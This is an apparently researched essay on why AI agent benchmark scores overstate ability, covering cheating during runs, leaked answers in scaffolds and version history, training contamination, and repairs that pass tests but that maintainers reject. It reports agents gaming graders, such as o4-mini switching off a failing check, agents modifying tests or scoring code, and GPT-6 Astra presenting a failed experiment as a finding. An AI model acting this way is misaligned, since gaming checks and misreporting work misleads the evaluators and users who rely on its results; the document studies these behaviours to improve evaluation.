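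The SWE-bench Verified percentages come from even fewer cases. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. In two of them, o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code. In five others, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, passed with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. One of those bugs caused a check in the program to fail when some keys and values overlapped. The suggested fix in the bug report was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini switched off the check. The 0.2% average across the five models comes entirely from o4-mini, which passed this way in 1% of its runs.

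The much higher rate on CVE-Bench seems to have a different cause, largely flaws in a few of the tasks. CAISI used 15 tasks from the benchmark, and different models found unintended solutions to the same few. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular known weakness in a piece of software and prove it by causing some effect, such as making a server stop responding. The grader checked only for the effect, and several models produced it by overwhelming the server with data. CAISI's instructions also hadn't told the models that they had to use the specified weakness, a rule it has since added.

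CAISI describes its rates as lower bounds. People checked every case of successful cheating it reports, but the search may have missed others. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark, so the table doesn't show which benchmarks are easiest to cheat on. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. In the Cybench analysis, for example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

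### Shares of runs and shares of passes

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit by the research team DebugML, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts, or 3.4%. This rate isn't directly comparable to CAISI's 0.3%, because CAISI divided the number of cheated passes by all runs, including failures, while DebugML divided by passes alone.

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and pass 100 times, and 3 of those passes come from looking up the answer. Cheated passes are then 0.3% of the runs and 3% of the passes. The two real figures would agree if about 9% of the runs in CAISI's collection had passed. CAISI doesn't give the overall number of passes, so its table doesn't allow this conversion. If its models passed more than about 9% of the time, the findings still differ somewhat.

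An evaluator who wants to correct a score needs to know what share of all runs were unearned passes, because that is the number of percentage points to subtract. Deciding how far to trust a pass requires the share of passes that were unearned. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which audited 3,810 passing transcripts from five groups of benchmarks, calls this second share the "integrity gap" and recommends reporting it next to the score.

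A later study found far more cheating by either measure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models and audited each transcript. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheated passes made up 37.1% of the passes and about 15% of all runs. That share of all runs is roughly fifty times the 0.3% CAISI found for Cybench. The two studies used different models, tasks and counting rules. CAISI counted only cheating that led directly to the solution, whereas Kouremetis counted passes that involved cheating. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase comes from newer models, but an evaluator in 2026 shouldn't take CAISI's 0.3% as the normal rate.

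### Answers supplied by the scaffold

In all of these cases, the agent took the shortcut during its run. Sometimes, though, developers have already put the answer in the scaffold (the software around the model).

Terminal-Bench's organisers found entries on its public leaderboard whose agents had access to solutions or tests. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The organisers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly. Another company's agent uploaded the tests for each task during set-up. The company said this was an accident, and the organisers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. An agent called ForgeCode started each run by writing a file of notes for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and added it to the file. The organisers listed this case as cheating too, but the only penalty they reported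 was changing the scores for those runs to zero.

Terminal-Bench's organisers call it cheating when the submitter changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, and they remove the whole submission. When the model exploits a loophole by itself, they call it reward hacking and fail only that run. (CAISI uses "cheating" for the model's behaviour, so readers need to check which meaning an audit uses.) The distinction determines whether the remaining passes count as evidence of the model's ability. If a model looked up 5 answers out of 50, the other 45 still count, but if the scaffold contained solutions, any of the 50 may have come from it.

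To find an answer supplied by the scaffold, a reviewer has to read what the model received before its first action. The actions alone may look proper, since the agent might only read its notes, make one correct edit and submit. A transcript that omits the scaffold's instructions and set-up steps could hide the problem.

Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, hosts 1,000 Terminal-Bench transcripts for testing how well models detect cheating. Most of the transcripts come from DebugML. The labels mark 469 as cheating by the scaffold, 373 as shortcuts in the task and 154 as clean. Because a test of reviewers needs many examples of cheating, these proportions don't estimate how often cheating happens.

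### The SWE-bench history leak

SWE-bench makes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed and gives the agent the project as it stood before the fix. In 2025, users discovered that the version history in some test environments still included later changes, among them the fix. Some agents had found these changes. The maintainers had written code to hide them, but it hadn't hidden all of them.

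By then the leaderboard contained many results. SWE-bench had also published the transcripts behind them, and CAISI points out that this allowed outsiders to assess how much the leak had affected past scores. With only the scores, they would have had to run the agents again. CAISI also read other evaluators' published transcripts and discovered that those evaluators had been testing without internet access, while its own agents were online.

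Comparing finished fixes with the reference fix is quicker than reading transcripts. A post by SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that checks past submissions for exact copies, ignoring comments. On SWE-bench Verified, submissions matched the reference on 6.7% of tasks on average, and no ordinary submission exceeded 13%. One outlier reached 78.7%, but its file held 2,236 answers for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and the rate on the 500 that counted was 3.2%. The author concluded that someone had uploaded the wrong file, probably with reference solutions mixed in by mistake.

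Comparing an agent's fix with the reference is useful for detecting wholesale copying, but it can't establish whether a particular agent copied. An honest agent will match the reference exactly if the right repair is to change one character, while an agent that copies a fix and renames a variable won't match exactly. The transcript shows whether the agent opened the reference fix before writing its own.

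Several benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench had the same leak:

- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the clean-up in SWE-bench Multilingual covered projects written in Python but not those in other languages. The researchers noticed this while inspecting the test environments by hand. After they removed the later history, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points.
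- Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found later history in the public environments of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks. It had inflated scores by up to 6.9 points.

A leak can also change which agent appears to be better. *Ouroboros* (2026) compares a new coding agent with another on SWE-bench Pro. Each agent had reached the reference solution on some tasks through the web or the project's history. Excluding every task where either had done this reversed the interpretation of the gap between them.

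### An unearned pass is not a failure

Subtracting the unearned passes from a model's score can misstate its true ability. An audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, shows why. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that a model reviewer read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The reviewer found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web.

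The original score was 87.1%, so the retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points. If Opus couldn't have solved any of those tasks by itself, its score would have been about 32%. Cursor then removed the project histories, blocked almost all internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus scored 73.0%, so it must have solved many of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

The transcript therefore shows that a particular pass is no evidence of ability, but not that the agent lacks the ability. The agent might have solved the task without the shortcut, and the only way to find out is to rerun the task with the shortcut removed. However, cutting off internet access also removes documentation and other legitimate help, which may explain part of the 14-point drop. Jain adds that the size of such gaps depends on the instructions, and that attempts to cheat increased when models were told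 to keep working without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, falling from 74.7% to 54.0% on the same benchmark.

### Would better benchmarks make inspection unnecessary?

One could reply that all these cases are faults in the tests. If the designers remove the later history, block websites that contain the answers and write graders that check the right thing, a pass will show that the agent has the capability being tested, and nobody will need to read transcripts.

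Repairing a benchmark protects every later run, while catching a false pass in review corrects only one result. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found problems with the set-up or scoring of many agent benchmarks and drew up a checklist for designers. Finding and fixing such problems can be partly automated. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that current models, given only the task description, could pass 323 of them (16%) without solving them. In their method, one model looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a second repairs the grader, and a third checks the repair.

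But designers have to know about a gap before they can close it, and people often find gaps by inspecting runs and environments. A repair can also miss part of the problem, as the Python-only clean-up did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* draws this conclusion from three attempted repairs. Checking that the maintainers have removed one route to an answer isn't enough, because the agent may still reach the same information by another. Evaluators therefore need to run agents on the repaired benchmark, audit those runs by the same standard, and confirm that an honest agent can still solve the task.

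Some gaps are unavoidable in a realistic test. Programmers and security researchers routinely look things up, and an evaluation that forbids this may underestimate what a model can do at work. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved sites. Any such access leaves some chance that an agent will find an answer.

Clearer instructions also reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. When Kouremetis added a list of forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter prompts. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a reviewer who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

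Even if newer models take fewer shortcuts, evaluators will still need to check how each one passes its tasks to know whether it follows that trend. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that continues, evaluators will find fewer false passes. However, the 2026 audit of 3,810 passes found that cheating often, though not always, increased from one generation of models to the next.

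Better design should come first, because it removes the most common false passes with little effort. Evaluators then need less inspection, but they still need some. OWE-Bench seems to reflect the same view. Agents were set to attack the benchmark during its development, and model reviewers still read every run.

### How closely the agents' shortcuts match the students'

Kratzke's four patterns from the Java courses all have counterparts among AI agents, though some are closer than others.

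| Student pattern | Nearest case among AI agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting: listing the grader's test cases | o4-mini adding special logic for the tests on SWE-bench Verified | Very close |
| Evasion: getting the right output without the required technique | Crashing a CVE-Bench server without using the specified weakness | Close |
| Redirection: calling the teacher's solution | Copying the fix from a project's history | Partial |
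| Injection: printing a grade for the grader to read | Changing the tests or scoring code | Close in aim, different in method |

Students and agents overfit in nearly the same way, and the remedy is nearly the same too. Kratzke recommended randomised tests, and CAISI suggests hidden tests that check different values from those the agent can see. Evasion is also similar, since both students and agents deliver exactly what the grader checks and skip what the task was meant to test.

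A closer parallel to redirection comes from outside SWE-bench. NIST reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, observed agents gaining access to an existing solution that the evaluators used to check the agents' work. METR also saw agents modify tests or scoring code, often successfully. Restoring the test files, as SWE-bench Verified does, guards against such interference, much as Kratzke's defence guarded against forged grades.

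Copying a fix from the history is less like redirection because the copied fix looks like any other correct repair. A teacher can catch redirection by reading the code, which contains a visible call to the teacher's solution.

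## Can inspection show that a model already knew the answer?

A transcript records an agent's search for an answer, but not what the model learned in training. If the model saw a fix in training, the agent may open the faulty file, change the right line and run the tests, as a good programmer would. Inspection is therefore much better at catching answers found during a run than answers learned in training.

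Searching the transcript for a mention of the source helps only a little. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in systems that run across several computers, looks for the number of the original bug report, which can show that an agent retrieved the answer. But a model could recall a bug without mentioning its number, as the paper acknowledges, so reviewers have to rely on less direct traces.

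### Traces of memory in a transcript

The clearest sign that a model already knew an answer is a correct answer that contradicts its working. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model in November 2025. The problem, from the American mathematics competition AIME, asks for m + n, where m/n is the probability, in lowest terms, that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple.

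The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. It wrote that the numerator and denominator add up to 237, but they add up to 60,671. The correct answer is 237, because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. The transcript alone leaves some doubt, since the model could conceivably have reduced the correct fraction without writing that down. Anthropic searched its training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers that its filters had missed. Outside reviewers can't search that data, and they wouldn't have suspected anything if the model hadn't wrongly subtracted 1.

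A detail that the task doesn't contain can also be strong evidence if it is hard to guess. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, although the bug report never explicitly asks for one. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2. A model is unlikely to invent that name and version by chance. But Django's public release notes list the change, so the model may have learned about it there without seeing the benchmark. The score is misleading either way, because an equally able model without this knowledge would fail. Other names are easier to guess. Another task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, and OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with that name themselves.

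An answer given before any analysis is weaker evidence that the model already knew it. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. On two tasks that others had suspected of being memorised, the model wrote the same fix, character for character, all five times. It answered in about five seconds without analysis, and the fix closely matched the official one. On six other tasks it analysed the problem first, and its fixes varied. On the ninth it answered at once, but its fix bore little resemblance to the official one. Song concludes that recall can be cleanly distinguished from reasoning. However, both repeated fixes involve only two lines of code, and Song chose three of the comparison tasks partly because fewer than half of leaderboard entries solve them. Easy problems also get quick, uniform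 answers, so difficulty could explain much of the contrast.

A close match with the reference solution is the weakest sign that a model already knew the answer, since an agent that didn't know it may write the same fix. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model may also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between its passing submissions and the reference solutions, but notes that this doesn't rule out memorisation.

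A match is stronger evidence of memorisation when it includes something arbitrary. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has a model reviewer estimate the probability that each fix was memorised. The reviewer gives weight to copied comments and ignores overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

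OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of both faulty tests and contamination. It first suspected its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

To find out how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, tests and official fix. It had 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. A second judge checked every case rated "strong" to see whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed the answer. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

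All three models reproduced an official fix or the exact wording of a description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published one example from each model, and some of these examples are stronger evidence than others.

- Gemini received only the number of a Django task and a request for its text and fix. It described the bug and wrote out the corrected code, with the right file and line numbers. Since the prompt contained nothing about the bug, this is very strong evidence.
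- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It proposed a check for a missing username or password, which is the condition in the official fix, although the hint didn't mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the check a few lines too early.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers. OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so memory of the old code would have been enough, and an agent working on the task could have read them in the project anyway.

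OpenAI concludes that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. Its examples establish that exposure happened at three companies, but not how much it raised the scores. OpenAI doesn't estimate the increase or give the share of tasks affected.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of tasks on which models had prior knowledge. Human experts showed models each bug report piece by piece, without the code, and compared the replies with a hidden reference. Every model tested showed task-specific knowledge on more than 65% of tasks, but this includes cases where the model only named a file or function that needed changing, which it might have inferred from general knowledge of Django. The models recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18% of tasks, and this figure is the better guide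 to memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to broken tasks, not contamination.

### Fresh tasks

Evaluators can also test for memory by changing what they give the model. The simplest way is to use tasks written after its training ended. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the online summary of Anthropic's report, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The competition took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised the official solutions. However, the competition has only six problems, and a good result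 on it doesn't show which older benchmark tasks the model passed from memory.

New problems can also resemble old ones. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) mentions that researchers found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition.

If old and new tasks are equally hard, comparing scores on them gives a rough idea of how much memory helps. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings. It sorts 40 tasks by difficulty and by whether the finding appeared before or after the model's training cutoff. A GPT-5 agent scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. It scored higher on older medium tasks than on newer ones (38.6 against 31.7), but lower on older hard tasks (18.2 against 22.5). The agent had no consistent advantage on older tasks, but the margins of error are as large as 22.6 points,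 so this comparison would miss a moderate effect.

### Altered versions of old tasks

An evaluator can also change an old task so that the memorised answer is no longer correct. In the AIME problem, replacing 2025 with 675 changes the answer from 237 to 117, but the same method still solves it. If a model still answers 237, this shows that it memorised the original answer.

Software projects are harder to alter because the program still has to work afterwards. Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept the bug and the tests the same.

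| Model | Passes, original projects | Passes, disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks only) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.27% is only about 19 tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks.

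The drop doesn't measure memorised fixes alone. Renaming caused most of it, and renaming also removes ordinary familiarity with a project, which is useful in a programmer's work. An agent can know where to look without already knowing the fix, as in one Django task where it reached the same fix in both versions but took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised one.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. It then altered 100 questions while keeping the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored slightly higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so Anthropic kept reporting CharXiv scores. It dropped MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images, because it had found many of the images in its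 data and couldn't make altered versions of similar difficulty.

BenchChecker removes tasks whose official fixes were probably in a model's training data and leaves the other tasks unchanged. It first tests whether the model can complete rare snippets from a project. Success suggests that the project was in the training data. It then checks whether the fix was still part of the project at the training cutoff. When Wu and colleagues removed the suspect tasks from two benchmarks, the top ten entries' pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. The remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons, since they come from code that programmers later removed or rewrote, but the trend still suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix.

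### Completing a partial prompt

In one test, the evaluator gives a model the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether it can complete the question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then solved the problem correctly. Many other questions could begin with those words, so the model must have seen this one.

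A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each problem's text and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did so for 3.8%. Both scored zero on problems published after the Qwen model's release.

Anand checked this test on seven models and 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, most of which the models could not have seen. When given 40% or 60% of a problem, the models never completed it exactly. When given 80%, they did so 8.6% of the time, because often only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. An evaluator who leaves enough text to complete can therefore treat an exact match as evidence that the model had seen the problem.

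Failure to complete the text is much weaker evidence than success. Anand also tested a model that other developers had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. Given the first 60% of each question, it completed only 2.6% of MATH-500, against 54.6% for the original. Anand suggests, without claiming proof, that the further training may have removed the ability to recite the questions but left the benefit of having seen them. He recommends treating a failure to complete the text as only weak evidence that a model had not seen the questions.

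### Correct work that isn't the student's own

Teachers face the same difficulty when a student hands in a program that a contractor or a chatbot wrote. The program can be faultless and pass every test. *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (Vahid, Pang and Denzler, 2024) describes a search for such programs in an introductory course at the University of California, Riverside, over three terms with about 100 students each. Students wrote their programs in an online system that saved every version they ran.

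Software first ranked the students by signs such as high marks earned in very little time, similarity to a classmate's code, or a style the course hadn't taught. The teachers then read the programs and their histories, and talked to the students who still seemed suspicious, asking about the work without accusing anyone.

Style was the main evidence in about two thirds of the cases that led to a penalty. Some programs used techniques from later in the course, and some students' habits, such as how far they indented a line, changed from one assignment to the next. This resembles the `edit_only` trace because both contain something the author had no obvious way of knowing. But a teacher knows what the course has covered, while an outside evaluator rarely knows what was in a model's training data.

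Version histories supply a different kind of evidence. Most students start with about 20 lines, run them and add more, but a copied program may appear all at once. Alzahrani and Vahid's *Detecting possible cheating in programming courses using drastic code change* introduces a tool that flags students whose first version is already a finished solution and students who abandon their own attempt and replace it. Of those who abandoned their attempt, 47% went on to try several copied solutions, looking for one that worked. A sudden change still needs investigation, because the student might have written the program themselves elsewhere and pasted it in. The method will also miss a student who retypes a bought program a few lines at a time, since that leaves an ordinary history.

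The conversations decided many of the cases. Students often couldn't explain the advanced techniques in their own code, but a few had programmed before and explained them easily. Vahid and colleagues penalised 30 students, all of whom eventually admitted to cheating. Someone else had written the programs for about half a dozen of them. The confessions are good evidence against wrongful penalties, although some students confessed only after seeing a lot of evidence. They don't show how many cheaters the teachers missed, particularly among students who had studied a bought program well enough to discuss it.

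### What questioning a model can establish

Asking a model to explain its fix is a poor way to tell whether it memorised the fix. A student who can't explain a program probably didn't write it, but a model can often explain a memorised fix as well as one it worked out, because it can read the code and describe what it does. Asking the model whether it remembered the answer is also inconclusive, because models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable.

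Questioning a model is a better way to find out what it knows before it sees the work. The evaluator starts a new conversation, provides no files or tools, and asks for details that the question doesn't reveal. If the model supplies them, as Gemini did, it must have learned them in training. DistDebug-Bench used this approach with GPT-5.4 on 66 bugs, giving it the bug report with its number, the report without the number, or only the number. The model always identified fewer of the relevant files and functions than when it could read the project, so memory alone can't explain its normal results, though it may have helped.

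A model that can recite a fix might still have found it unaided, as might a model that looked one up during the run. But it is hard to remove one memory from a trained model and run the task again. The nearest substitute is to question the model to find tasks it seems to remember, then compare its results on the original and altered versions. Chen and colleagues came close to this with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Its pass rate fell by 14.4 points on the altered versions, the largest drop of the four models. They would also have needed to test it on the other 200 tasks to attribute the size of that drop to memory.

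## What does inspection find when nobody has cheated?

A score can be wrong even when the agent neither found nor remembered a leaked answer and did not tamper with the grader. Its fix may pass every test even though the project's programmers would reject it. The agent may also do exactly what the task asked and fail because the tests or the answer key contain a mistake. Reviewers have found many errors of both kinds in widely used benchmarks.

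### Would the project accept the repair?

In an open-source software project, a few programmers called maintainers review each proposed change to the shared code and either accept it or ask for improvements. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair passes or fails on the benchmark's tests alone, without this review. In March 2026, METR published a study in which it asked maintainers to judge the repairs as well.

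METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three of the benchmark's twelve projects supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the grader. These changes came from existing runs by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted at the time.

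The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. They could sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a change from the project's past. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to work without the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change, so METR told them the changes had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones, and this exception favours the agents.

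The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for their own inconsistency, was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing changes being unfit to merge. The maintainers were judging the finished result, so the gap can't be dismissed on the grounds that only results matter.

### How the adjustment works

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR can't reasonably expect a model to do better, so it measures each acceptance rate against 68% instead of 100%.

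Suppose 74% of a model's repairs pass the grader and the maintainers would accept 34%. The raw gap is 40 points. The maintainers accept 68% of human-written changes, so dividing 34% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The grader's 74% needs no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the grader. The adjusted gap is therefore 24 points.

METR reports a raw gap of 34.9 points and an adjusted gap of 24.2. From these two numbers one can work out the approximate averages behind them:

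| | Grader | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. Its baseline comes from only 47 reviews and could plausibly be ten points too high or too low, which METR's margins of error don't account for. The gap would be about 18 points with a baseline of 58% and about 29 points with a baseline of 78%, so it is large in either case.

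The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers rejecting changes over small details. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and METR repeated the analysis counting any change more than 80% of the way there as a success. Around 85% of the human-written changes met this threshold. The models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them.

### Why the maintainers said no

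The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed in their core function because they didn't fix the reported bug or contained bugs of their own. Some fixed the bug but broke other code. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

A repair that leaves the bug in place is a false pass. A poorly written repair that fixes the bug is a false pass only if the claim is that the agent's work is ready to use, not just that the agent can fix bugs.

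The reasons for rejection also changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing repairs had faults in their core function. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Many repairs that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Someone who saw only the pass rates would have thought Opus 4 was a clear step forward for these projects and GPT-5 was about as useful as Sonnet 4.5.

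METR's *Research Update* describes a smaller, earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as written. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that reviewers in the later study were told to overlook. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing change. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

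### What the maintainer study leaves open

METR's data cover five models, too few to establish whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the standard error is 5.5 points, and METR treats this as weak evidence. When METR kept only the four models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

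The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of this variation may come from the reviewers rather than the code.

METR also converted the results into a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time, but METR considers the large difference between them solid.

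These results don't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It also doesn't treat the 68% as a human score that can be fairly compared with the agents' score, and it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

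### Right answers and proofs in mathematics

A mathematics benchmark that checks only final answers also misses gaps in reasoning. Take the question "What is the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x?" A solver could try x = 1/2, 1 and 2, get 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and answer 2. This is correct, but three trials can't rule out a smaller value. A proof has to cover every x, for example by noting that x + 1/x − 2 is the square of √x − 1/√x and so is never negative. An answer checker would give full marks to both this solver and one who proved the result, while an examiner marking proofs would give the first solver very few.

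Relying on a few trials, like crossing out the sixes in 26/65 to get 2/5, can give the right answer to one question and fail on others. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Anyone who concluded from those forty cases that it always gives a prime would be wrong, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

The hand-read solutions behind the term "miracle steps" had faults like this, but they came from one small model. The strongest models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Claude Mythos Preview's result on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires complete written proofs, showed that proof writing has improved too. Neither result measures how often a current model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning.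 To measure that, mathematicians would have to mark the working behind answers that a grader had already accepted.

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so evaluators can judge only the proof. A model can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. The outcome score then covers the whole argument, and a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

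### Similar benchmark scores, different work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the overlapping results of different models. In autumn 2026 it gave models some of its employees' tasks and had the results graded by hand.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on the October round, which included designing graphics and planning research projects. The graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, and a model's score was the share of those criteria its work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

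Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 put so much information in a graphic that it was hard to read, although the model had plenty of examples of Epoch's style. The models did better on clearly defined work, and Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

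In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

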